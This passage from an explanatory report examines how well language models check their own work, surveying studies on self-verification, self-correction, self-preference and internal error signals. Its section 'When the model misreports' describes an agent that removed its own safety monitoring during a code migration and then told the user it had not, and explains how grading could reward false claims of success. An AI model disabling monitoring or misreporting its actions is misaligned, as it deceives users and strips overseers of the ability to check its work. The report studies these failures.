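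With GPT-5.5, the fallible reviewer raises the cost. Most attempts are now good, so most rejections are mistakes, and the expert spends more time redoing good work than replacing bad work. Compared with using every attempt unchecked, a flawless reviewer costs $930 for each substandard attempt replaced, and the fallible one about $1,500. A firm that would lose $1,200 from each bad attempt should therefore pay for the flawless check but not the fallible one.

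The 82% will probably change as models improve. Feigh compares checking AI output to airport security screening, where inspectors miss unusual threats more often than common ones. A reviewer expects to find faults when three in five attempts are bad, but may start approving work without checking it carefully when only three in twenty are. The last row of the table could then understate how many bad attempts reviewers miss.

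A second checker finds more errors, but at a higher cost per error. In the earlier worked example, the first person caught 80 of the 100 errors at $250 each. If an equally good colleague checked the 920 outputs the first person accepted, the colleague would catch 16 of the remaining 20 errors for $18,400, or $1,150 each. In practice the cost per error would probably be higher, because the errors the first person missed are likely to be harder to catch.

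### What moves the estimates

GDPval uses the median wage for each occupation, which works out at about $54 an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their experts, who averaged 14 years of experience, would probably cost more. Doubling every wage would double both the $86 review and the $361 task, so GPT-5 would still be about 1.18 times cheaper than the expert, but the gap between a human check and a machine check would double. For an oncologist at $500 an hour, the top rate mentioned earlier, a 109-minute review costs about $908.

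Expertise speeds up both checking AI output and doing the task without AI. The programmers in METR's study knew their projects well enough to spot bad suggestions, so they often had little to gain from AI. Becker and colleagues found moderate evidence that AI slowed them down more on familiar kinds of task. A less experienced programmer might save more time with AI but also miss more of its mistakes. A study that measured only time would then make AI look more useful to the novice than to the expert.

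Longer output takes longer to read, and a model can easily add length. Programmers in METR's study wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of expected work when they could use AI. In Faros's data, the average pull request grew by 51.3% as teams used more AI. Some of the extra code, such as tests, may be useful, but a reviewer has to read it to find out. An estimate of checking time based on human-written work will therefore be too low if the model's version is longer.

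Depth of review probably varies the most. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". At the other extreme, they propose that auditors question AI developers in person to confirm that somebody understands what their agents have built. They estimate that a trial of at least 22 such audits would take auditors about 1,000 hours, or roughly 45 hours each. Organisations might call a two-minute skim, GDPval's 109 minutes and a 45-hour audit all human review, so a price for human checking means little without a description of what the person did.

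The result also depends on what the checker would have done otherwise. GDPval counts the cost of reviewing the AI's work but assumes that nobody reviews the expert's. If reviewing the expert's work also costs $86, the expert's version costs $447 and the GPT-5 route costs $359, so the AI's cost advantage grows from 1.18 to 1.24 times. Checking costs Bergens Tidende little because the reporter would have written the story anyway. Other work would not be done at all without AI, such as a report that nobody would pay an expert $361 to write. Using AI for that report saves no expert's fee, so the buyer has to decide whether the report is worth the $86 it costs to check.

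## Whether a model detects its own errors

A self-check usually takes so little compute that it is worth running even if it misses many errors, but only if the model rejects wrong answers more often than correct ones. Researchers have measured this since at least 2022.

### Early results

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had Anthropic's models answer questions, then showed each model its own answers and asked whether each was true or false. They scored each answer by the probability the model assigned to "true". The tasks included trivia, arithmetic, word problems and short programs. The largest model's answers that scored above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall. This difference grew with model size, which suggests that the ability to judge answers improved faster with size than the ability to produce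 them.

Unless the prompt included solved examples, the scores were poorly calibrated, and most were close to 50% whether the answer was right or wrong. Answers from smaller models were also easier for models of every size to judge than answers from larger ones. A capable model's mistakes are presumably more plausible, which would make it harder for the model to check its own work.

A model might use judgements of its own answers to improve them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this by having models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% for GPT-3.5 and from 95.5% to 89.0% for GPT-4. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. Many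 of the wrong options in that test are plausible, and the request for a review seems to have pushed the model towards them.

Earlier papers had reported large gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues traced some of these gains to the stopping rule. The experimenters had checked each answer against the answer key and stopped as soon as it was correct, so the model could not change a correct answer to a wrong one. With that rule, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA rose to 89.7% instead of falling.

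Random guessing would have done almost as well. Each question has five options, so someone who learns that their answer is wrong and guesses among the four remaining options has a 50% chance of finding the right one within two more tries. That would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%.

Another reported gain from self-correction came from a poor first prompt. On a writing task with set requirements, self-correction raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%, but the review instructions explained the requirements better than the first prompt had. When Huang and colleagues put a full explanation in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before self-correction and 75.1% after it.

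### How much a self-check adds

The broadest direct test is the 2025 study by Lu and colleagues, in which models checked their own answers, answers from other models in the same family (such as a larger or smaller Qwen2.5), and answers from models in other families. The checker saw the question and an answer that the prompt attributed to a student, reasoned step by step and gave a verdict. The self-checks therefore took place in a fresh context, and the model was not told that the answer was its own.

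Lu and colleagues judge each pairing by its verifier gain, the checker's precision minus the generator's accuracy. A high share of right verdicts, like a high agreement rate, can hide a gain close to zero. Suppose 900 of a generator's 1,000 answers are correct, and the checker accepts 882 of those and 90 of the 100 wrong ones. Its verdicts are right 89.2% of the time, but its precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, is 90.7%. The generator's accuracy is 90%, so the gain is 0.7 percentage points.

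Lu and colleagues tested whether verifier gain predicts the actual improvement from retrying. In all 144 generator-checker pairings of 12 models, the generator retried until the checker accepted an answer, up to ten times. Verifier gain predicted the improvement well, and better with ten attempts than with three.

Self-verification gave the smallest gains, and verification by a model from a different family gave the largest. Models that were better at solving problems were not better at improving their own results, because they accepted more of their own wrong answers. In the two Qwen families for which Lu and colleagues could compare models before and after training aimed at reasoning, the training made the models much better at solving problems but reduced the gain from self-verification.

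Part of this pattern arises because verifier gain can't exceed the generator's error rate. A model that is right 95% of the time can gain at most five percentage points from any checker. When a strong model checks other families' work, much of that work comes from weaker models, so it contains more errors to remove, and some of them are probably easier to spot.

*Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, avoids this problem. It looks only at wrong answers and adjusts for each checker's overall leniency and for how often checkers accept each generator's errors. All six models were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own.

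Lu and colleagues suggest that self-checks add little to reasoning models because these models already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek, but in only 1% to 2% from Llama3 and Qwen2.5, which gained somewhat more from self-checks.

This could also explain why strong models accept so many of their own errors. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes while working and catches 60 of them before it answers. It has already missed the other 40 once, so it will probably miss most of them again on a second check. But the evidence for this explanation is weak, because the model families differ in many other ways and a model can write "wait" without checking anything.

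The study tested only open models with at most 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and many were much smaller. The results may not apply to the largest commercial models.

### Comparing self-checks with answer probabilities

A self-check also has to detect errors better than the probability the model assigned to its answer, which is available without a separate check. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token, so software can calculate the probability of the whole answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If an answer consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its total probability is 0.36. Longer answers tend to have lower totals, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which is 0.71 here.

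*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared both scores with self-verification in five small open models. Each model chose the option with the highest average probability and then judged whether that choice was correct. The self-verification score was the probability the model gave to "true", as in the study by Kadavath and colleagues. The two tests were ARC-Challenge, which consists of difficult science questions for schoolchildren, and TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

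| Model | ARC: self-check | ARC: average probability | ARC: total probability | TruthfulQA: self-check | TruthfulQA: average probability | TruthfulQA: total probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.886 | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.667 | 0.593 | 0.742 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.765 | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.548 | 0.611 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 0.759 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.608 | 0.590 | 0.659 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.525 | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.363 | 0.562 | 0.503 |
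| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.463 | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.494 | 0.614 | 0.578 |

On the science questions, the self-check was the best score for three of the five models. On the misconceptions, total probability did better than the self-check for all five, and TinyLlama's self-check usually gave wrong answers higher scores than correct ones there. Phalod suggests that a model may detect a mistake in its reasoning but not a false statement that reads fluently, though the two tests differ in too many ways to be sure.

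The DeepSeek result is weak evidence about reasoning models. The model's developers trained it to write out its reasoning before it answers, but Phalod's method didn't let it do so. It got only 28% of the science questions right, when random guessing among four options would get about 25%.

A buyer cares most about how many answers they can use without a further check. Suppose they tolerate errors in at most 10% of the answers they accept. With Qwen-7B on the science questions, they can keep 46% of the answers using the self-check, 33% using total probability, and 1% using average probability. On TruthfulQA, they can keep only 0.3% using the self-check, but 12% using total probability.

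The best score also depends on how many answers the buyer wants to keep. If they keep the highest-scoring 80% of Qwen-7B's science answers, 27.1% of those are wrong with the self-check and 23.5% with total probability, even though the self-check has a much higher AUROC. Phalod's total-probability method also uses total probability to pick each answer in the first place, which probably gave it more correct answers. For multiple-choice questions, a buyer with access to the probabilities should try them before paying for a second query.

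### When revision spoils correct answers

Self-correction is riskier than self-verification because the model replaces its answer. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) counted how many answers revision fixed and how many it made wrong, testing 29 open models on GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim). Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

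Let r be the share of wrong answers that revision fixes (the recovery rate) and h the share of correct answers that it spoils (the harm rate). If the model's first answer is right with probability p, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × r − p × h

Revision therefore helps only if p is less than r / (r + h). For example, in Zhang's results, Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ both fixed 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller model changed 19.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones, while the larger model did so for only 5.4%. Yet revision raised the smaller model's accuracy by 25.5 points and lowered the larger model's by 1.1.

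The smaller model started with 17% of its answers correct, far below its break-even point of 65%. The larger model started at 89%, just above its break-even point of 87%. As models improve, revision must spoil a smaller share of correct answers to be worth using. If a model is right 98% of the time and can fix half of its errors, spoiling just over 1% of its correct answers cancels the benefit.

The 25.5-point gain may be weak evidence of checking. GPT-3.5 had solved 76% of the same problems in 2023, which suggests that the first prompt or the scoring rules lowered Llama's score to 17%. Revision may simply have given Llama a second chance to answer properly. Zhang also used different prompts and scoring rules for different models, so comparisons between the models are uncertain.

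Zhang asked 11 models to revise their BoolQ answers, using five versions of the request, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it the least. The more strongly the prompt encouraged a change, the more correct answers the models changed to wrong ones, and the extra corrections did not make up for these new errors.

Another option is to revise only some answers. Revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ from 80.8% to 72.3%, but revising only those that a small program predicted would benefit raised it to 86.0%. Zhang treats this result as exploratory, and the program has to be trained on answers already known to be right or wrong. A firm without such answers can send whatever the model rejects to a person. This avoids spoiling correct answers, but the firm then pays people to check the correct answers that the model wrongly rejected.

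### Newer models and different kinds of task

No published study appears to have measured how often the current flagship models, such as Claude Fable and GPT-6 Astra, accept their own wrong answers. The nearest evidence comes from *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), in which models carried out experiments and gave a range for each result. Fable's ranges contained the true value 99% of the time at its default setting and 80% at its low-effort setting. Astra's contained it 94% of the time at its default setting. A buyer can't infer a false acceptance rate from these figures, because stating how uncertain a measurement is differs from recognising that a finished answer is wrong.

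Tests of slightly older commercial models gave very different results depending on the kind of task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models answer and then revise without outside information. The gains were clearest on SAT, a puzzle in which the solver sets variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. As with a sudoku, a solution is much easier to check than to find.

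They also used BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning problems, and HLE, a set of expert-level exam questions. The table shows their results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and for Google's Gemini Pro models (Gemini 2.5 Pro on HLE and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on the other datasets). The last two columns are percentages of all questions.

| Task | Model | Correct before revision | Correct after revision | Wrong answers fixed | Correct answers spoiled |
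|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Haiku | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| SAT | Gemini | 97.0% | 100% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| BBEH, open-ended | Haiku | 28.8% | 31.9% | 9.9% | 6.8% |
| BBEH, open-ended | Gemini | 80.9% | 82.3% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | Haiku | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | Gemini | 84.0% | 85.1% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| HLE, multiple choice | Haiku | 11.0% | 13.5% | 11.0% | 8.5% |
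| HLE, multiple choice | Gemini | 34.2% | 35.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

On SAT, neither model changed a correct answer to a wrong one, and the worst of the five models did so on only 2.1% of the puzzles. A model that simply tried again would have done so more often, so these models were probably checking their answers against the puzzles' conditions. In the test by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4 rejected 96% of correct graph colourings. The puzzles and prompts differ, but models seem to have become much better at this kind of check.

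On the exam questions, by contrast, Haiku changed more than three-quarters of its few right answers to wrong ones. Many of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, which a second guess then replaced. Gemini's revisions changed whether its answer was right on a fifth of the questions, but the net gain was only 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Within BBEH, Stav and colleagues found larger gains on the kinds of problem that two other models had rated as easier to verify.

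Recognising the right answer to a factual question can be easier than recalling it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked GPT-5.4 about basketball scores from around 2013. It recalled the right score 50% of the time. When given a score, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. If it judged its own answers equally well, 87% of those it accepted would be right, compared with 50% of all its answers.

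A model probably judges its own wrong answers less well than it judges the false scores, because the researchers made up those scores, whereas a model's own wrong answer is one it already rated as likely. This may be why Lu and colleagues found so little benefit from self-checks on factual recall. More reasoning effort did not improve GPT-5.4's overall accuracy at judging facts, and it made the model more likely to accept both true and false statements.

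Outdated facts are especially hard for models to catch. Davidson and colleagues trained small models on a fact and then on a changed version of it. The models gave the new answer but confirmed both versions. The researchers saw a weaker form of this in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, which were worse at rejecting a wrong song for a chart position if the song had held that position a week earlier or later. For facts that change, looking up the current answer is safer than asking the model again.

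Models have even more trouble detecting errors in long pieces of work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models of the time 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. A fresh session of the same model, with read-only access to the finished patch and the surrounding code, then estimated the chance that the patch was correct. The researchers also collected estimates before work began, and from reviewers told to look for bugs.

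| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Average estimate after reading the patch | AUROC after reading the patch | AUROC before any work | AUROC when looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

All three models overestimated their success, by 34 to 55 points. Reading the patch didn't help them tell good work from bad, since they did at least as well before it was written. With only 100 tasks, the differences in AUROC could be due to chance, but the gaps between estimated and actual success are too large for that. Some correct patches may have failed because the tests were too strict, as happened with the Django repairs described earlier, but this is unlikely to account for such large gaps.

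Looking for bugs lowered the estimates and raised the cost of a check from $0.23 to $0.52. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for good and bad patches, so they separated the two no better than before. The other two models lowered their estimates more for bad patches, but with so few tasks this too could be chance.

A firm might accept every patch with an estimate of at least 70%. Across the three models, 72% of the failed patches scored that high in ordinary reviews, and 45% did when the reviewer looked for bugs. About 28% of all patches passed the tests. Even if all of those scored at least 70%, only 35% of the accepted patches would be correct with ordinary reviews and 46% with the search for bugs, so a firm could not merge code on that basis.

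Estimates during the work are not reliable either. Three-quarters of the way through a task, Claude's average estimate had fallen to 17%, but the drop was about as large on tasks that later succeeded as on those that failed. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) found the opposite bias in eight recent models on tasks in which an agent acts on its surroundings. In the later stages, the models overestimated how much they had completed by 11 to 22 points, though their assessments became more accurate after they stopped.

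Self-checks are therefore most useful when the task states every requirement and the model can test them one at a time. GPT-5.3-Codex caught 74% of the faulty specifications when it checked its own, which suggests that self-checks can also be useful beyond puzzles. For recalled facts and exam questions, a self-check only weakly separates right answers from wrong ones, and letting the model replace its answer can make the results worse. For long programming tasks, a model's review of its own patch is hardly worth its 23-cent cost unless the check can also run the code.

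## Why models are lenient towards their own work

When a model accepts its own mistake, the remedy depends on the cause. Asking again in a new session may be enough if the model accepted the mistake because the answer appeared in its own earlier turn, but it will not help if the model lacks a fact it needs to spot the mistake. Researchers have therefore tried to separate the causes by changing one thing at a time, such as who wrote the answer or where it appears in the conversation.

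### Missing knowledge

Someone who believes Sydney is the capital of Australia will write "Sydney" in a quiz and mark it correct when checking their own paper, because the gap in knowledge that caused the error also keeps them from noticing it.

*Verification Mirage* tested six small open models that answer questions about medical images. When the models checked their own work, they accepted 71% of the wrong answers on average. To test whether seeing the proposed answer had swayed them, the researchers took 1,503 wrong answers and had the same model answer each question again without seeing its first attempt. Of the new answers, 8% were correct, 76% repeated the original error or were compatible with it, and the rest were wrong in some other way or unclear. Hiding the first answer therefore helped little. But a model asked the same question twice tends to give the same answer whatever the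 reason for its mistake, so the repetition doesn't prove that the model lacked the knowledge to answer correctly.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, five models judged statements about whether a marked region lay in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. Their verdicts were correct on 48% of attempts without help, 57% when the prompt included the coordinate that settled the question, and 44% when it included a true but irrelevant coordinate. Guessing would have been correct 50% of the time. Missing information was therefore part of the problem, but these models often failed to use the information even when they had it.

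If models are lenient towards their own errors because they lack knowledge, they should be just as lenient towards other models' errors on questions they can't answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by repeating four earlier studies of *self-preference*, the tendency of a model to favour its own output. Those studies showed a model acting as judge its own answer beside another model's, and counted how often it chose its own when the other was better. But a judge that can't solve the problem may be choosing almost at random, so Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer to the same question. They then measured whether the judge became less likely to choose the wrong answer.

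Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, gave its own wrong answers to MATH-500 problems a 28% chance of being better on average, but it gave other models' wrong answers a slightly higher chance. By contrast, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance, 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. The models in this study are now old, but the result is a reason for caution about any test of self-preference that doesn't include other models' mistakes on the same questions.

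### Own errors and other models' errors

*Verification Mirage* makes a similar comparison with single answers instead of pairs and finds a much clearer effect. Each of the six models judged every wrong answer from all six, so every acceptance was a false acceptance. The models were not told which model had written each answer, and they made 122,364 judgements in total.

The paper reports its results as *odds ratios*. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a checker that accepts 60% of wrong answers accepts them at odds of 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. Each ratio here is the odds that a model accepts its own wrong answers divided by the odds that it accepts other models' wrong answers. The six models' ratios range from 2.32 to 8.53. If a model accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers, a ratio of 2.32 means that it accepts 78% of its own, and 8.53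 means that it accepts 93%.

To allow for lenient checkers and for generators whose mistakes are convincing, the paper's statistical model has a separate term for each:

log(odds of acceptance) = checker's leniency + generator's persuasiveness + dataset + own-answer term

The own-answer term applies only when the checker and the generator are the same model, and it gives the odds ratio. Other terms account for differences between questions.

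Suppose model Y accepts model Z's wrong answers at odds of 1 and model X's at odds of 2, so X's wrong answers have twice the odds of being accepted. X is a more lenient checker and accepts Z's wrong answers at odds of 3. If authorship made no difference, X would accept its own wrong answers at odds of 3 × 2, or 6. If it actually accepts them at odds of 18, its odds ratio is 18 / 6, or 3.

A model might also accept its own answers more readily whether they are right or wrong. To test this, the researchers had all six models check a set of 1,200 answers, half of them correct. The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points more often each checker accepted its own answers than other models', after similar adjustments.

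| Checker | Odds ratio, own wrong answers (main test) | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of own correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |

On average, the checkers favoured their own wrong answers by 17.6 points and their own correct answers by 10.5. A general preference for their own answers could therefore account for more than half of the leniency towards their own errors. Gemma-4 accounts for much of the remaining 7.1 points, since the average for the other five models is only 3.3.

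The odds ratios may also overstate the role of authorship. Some of the other models' mistakes are on questions the checker answered correctly, which makes them easier to reject. The terms for individual questions should correct for some of this, but perhaps not all, whereas Roytburg's comparison used only questions the judge had got wrong. A model's own wrong answers also have an advantage because, as noted earlier, the model already rated them as likely. The researchers don't claim to know the cause, but mention shared blind spots and answer style as possibilities.

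Some stronger models are not especially lenient towards their own work. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of checking on very difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed errors most often in its own work, but GPT-5 also missed errors most often in Gemini's work, and caught them more reliably in its own. All three checkers in that comparison caught errors most easily in the work of the weakest model, Claude Sonnet 4. This may be because the subtlety of a mistake matters more than which model made it.

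### Position in the conversation

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software problems from SWE-bench and rate each patch's correctness on a ten-point scale, then ran the tests to see which patches worked. The model rated the same patch in three settings: in the turn in which it wrote the patch, in a later turn when the user asked for a rating, and in a fresh context where the user supplied the patch as code to judge. Because the code is the same each time, neither its quality nor its style can explain a change in the rating.

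The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 when the patch was in an earlier turn and 0.89 when the model rated it in the same turn. A wrong patch was therefore roughly ten times as likely to be rated above a correct one in the same turn as in a fresh context. The AUROC fell mainly because ratings rose more for wrong patches than for correct ones.

The AUROC fell only when a model judged its own code in its own turn. When another model had written the code, it was 0.99 in both the same-turn and the earlier-turn formats, so position alone doesn't produce the effect. A developer who tests a checker on stored patches from other models could miss the loss, measuring 0.99 and then deploying the checker where it achieves 0.89. The role of authorship may also explain why Song's reviewers did no better without the conversation history, since Song had planted the errors in that experiment.

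Telling the model who wrote the code has a much smaller effect. Khullar and colleagues tested this with ratings of security risk instead of correctness. The average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or no author.

The size of the drop is more informative than the scores themselves. An AUROC of 0.99 is far above the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues measured when models reviewed finished patches for harder tasks, also in a fresh context. The paper that reports the drop also doesn't make clear whether its figures for a model's own code describe GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. Opening a new session is an easy way to remove this source of leniency, but it can't give a checker an ability it lacks.

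### Familiar wording

A model assigns high probabilities to its own phrasing, since it used those probabilities to choose the words. Researchers measure how familiar a text is to a model with *perplexity*, which is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The three-token answer from the earlier example, with a mean of 0.71, has a perplexity of 1.4. Less familiar text has a higher perplexity.

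Model judges seem to reward low perplexity. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Wataoka and colleagues in which judges rated low-perplexity text more highly than human raters did. A judge with this bias would favour its own answers even without recognising them, and would also favour another model's answer if the wording was familiar.

Ansari and colleagues had eight models from 2026 answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each one. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. Part of this gap arises because the other judges also move their own answers up, which pushes the rest down. If all eight judges favoured their own answers equally, each would be raising its own by about 1.07 places.

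The gap was present when the authors' names were hidden, and showing them reduced it by only 0.09 places, so the judges were responding to something in the answers. One possible explanation is familiar wording. Another is that a model writes and judges by the same standards. If a model's standard for good medical advice includes long lists of precautions, it will write them into its answers and reward them when judging.

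The effect varied from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5's effect of 0.97 was close to the highest possible for it, because the other judges placed its answers second on average and it ranked nearly all of them first. These figures measure disagreement between judges, so they don't show which judge was right. The study's review by doctors is unfinished.

Other studies find less self-preference once they control for quality. Panickssery and colleagues had found evidence that GPT-4 favoured its own news summaries. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment with their comparison, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summaries than other models' inferior summaries. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference among ten judges after similar adjustments. One judge, Kimi K2.6,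 rated its own selections far above other models', but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. The paper also found that labelling work as the judge's own or as someone else's biased ratings, so stating authorship may matter more in some settings than it did in Khullar's test.

Familiar wording is therefore a plausible contributor with uncertain weight. It can't explain the drop in Khullar's experiment, where the wording never changed.

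### Internal signals of error

A model can contain information about an error and still accept the answer. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. They asked Gemma 3 27B 7,227 trivia questions, and it answered 75.5% correctly. When they showed the model each of its answers and asked whether it was correct, it accepted 98% of the correct ones and 68% of the wrong ones.

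Part of this leniency comes from where the model sets its threshold. *Sensitivity*, or d′, measures how well a checker can tell right answers from wrong ones, separately from its general readiness to say yes. It is the distance between the average scores of right and wrong answers, in standard deviations. Gemma's was 1.67. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, a checker with the same sensitivity and no bias towards yes would reject about 20% of the correct answers and accept about 20% of the wrong ones, which would raise precision from 82% to 92%. This may be optimistic, since the confidence Gemma stated when it answered had an AUROC of only 0.74.

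Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers that it hadn't produced than its own. Its sensitivity was 2.57 for plausible wrong answers supplied by the researchers and 5.08 for unrelated ones, and it was less biased towards answering yes. This supports the earlier suspicion that GPT-5.4's success at rejecting invented basketball scores overstates its ability to catch its own mistakes.

The researchers also examined Gemma's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They trained a *probe*, a simple statistical model that makes predictions from activations, on the line break just after the answer, which Gemma processes before the request to check. Among wrong answers, the probe predicted which ones Gemma would accept with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.72 for Gemma's stated confidence and answer probabilities combined.

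This result shows that the verdict is largely settled before anyone asks for it, but not that the verdict leaves information out, because the probe was predicting the verdict itself. In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues scrambled the answer inside Gemma, which almost destroyed its ability to detect errors. Restoring the activations at the line break alone brought back about three-quarters of that ability, so Gemma evidently can use those activations when it gives its verdict.

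Gemma's second answers give better evidence of unused information. When the researchers asked for a second answer, Gemma changed 27% of the wrong answers that it had just accepted, although the request may have prompted some of those changes. Across all 856 wrong answers that it changed, the probe predicted which replacements would be correct with an AUROC of 0.61. The model's visible signals scored 0.48, no better than chance. The activations therefore contain some information that the model's statements don't convey, but that information only weakly predicts which replacements will be correct.

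In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted an arithmetic slip, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into a model's reasoning about a GSM8K problem and let the model continue. In 55% to 78% of cases, three DeepSeek-R1 models carried the slip through to a wrong conclusion in their reasoning, then gave the correct final answer. They openly corrected the slip less than 6% of the time. The same thing happened on new problems that the models couldn't have memorised.

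The models rarely recovered in this way from their own mistakes. Phan and colleagues report that at most 1.9% of ordinary runs reached a correct answer after wrong reasoning, but most ordinary runs contained no mistake to recover from. Among runs with wrong reasoning, the three models recovered in 7% to 11% of cases on GSM8K, still far below their rate for planted slips. A model that can add 3 and 4 has the information it needs to reject 6 as their sum, whereas its own mistakes occur mostly on problems where it lacks something it needs.

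If a model has some internal signal that its answer is wrong, reading that signal better could catch more errors without giving the model new facts. Phan and colleagues made models better at identifying mistakes by strengthening the pattern of activations associated with silent recovery. Most buyers can't do this because they have no access to commercial models' activations. They can still ask for a score instead of a yes or no and set a stricter threshold, provided they have some answers of known correctness to set it with. Neither method will help if the model has no information that conflicts with its error, and the check then has to use outside information.

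### When the model misreports

The explanations so far cover honest errors, in which a checker accepts bad work because it misses the fault. A model can also report something that conflicts with information it has. Training can encourage this if it rewards work for looking correct.

As an invented example, suppose a grader gives a model 1 point for work it accepts as finished, 0.2 for admitting failure and 0 for a false claim of success that it catches. If the grader catches 70% of false claims, each one earns 0.3 points on average, more than admitting failure does, so training would favour false claims even if the model's activations clearly represented the failure. Admitting failure would score higher only if the grader caught more than 80% of false claims.

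In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had falsely reported its own actions. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agent was moving a program and removed its safety monitoring to match a reference version, then told the user it had not. The agent had considered whether to preserve the monitoring, so it probably removed it deliberately, although it could have lost track of the change by the time it answered.

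The case doesn't show that training rewarded the denial. OpenAI said it had no "satisfying explanation", and The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had not determined whether the agent was following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

A user may be unable to tell an honest error from a misreport, because in both cases the model says confidently that the work is fine. A fresh context or a stricter threshold may help a checker that overlooks faults, but the user still relies on the model to report what it finds. The user had to look at the code to learn whether the monitor was still there.

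## Whether training or more computation makes self-checks reliable

Developers have trained models mainly to produce good answers, not to judge them. Self-checks may therefore be weak only until developers also reward good judgement or users pay for more checking.

### Rewarding correct verdicts

The usual method is *reinforcement learning*. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores each one, and the training software adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, used it to train three small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, to judge their own answers. Each of the 1,000 training steps had four parts:

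1. The model answered a batch of mathematics problems, eight times each.
2. A program compared every answer with an answer key and labelled it right or wrong.
3. The software threw out unusable answers and any problem the model had never solved. From the rest it picked a varied set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so that a model could not score well by always giving the same verdict.
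4. The model judged each selected answer eight times and earned a reward whenever its verdict matched the label.

The size of each adjustment depends on how a verdict compares with the other seven on the same answer:

adjustment = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

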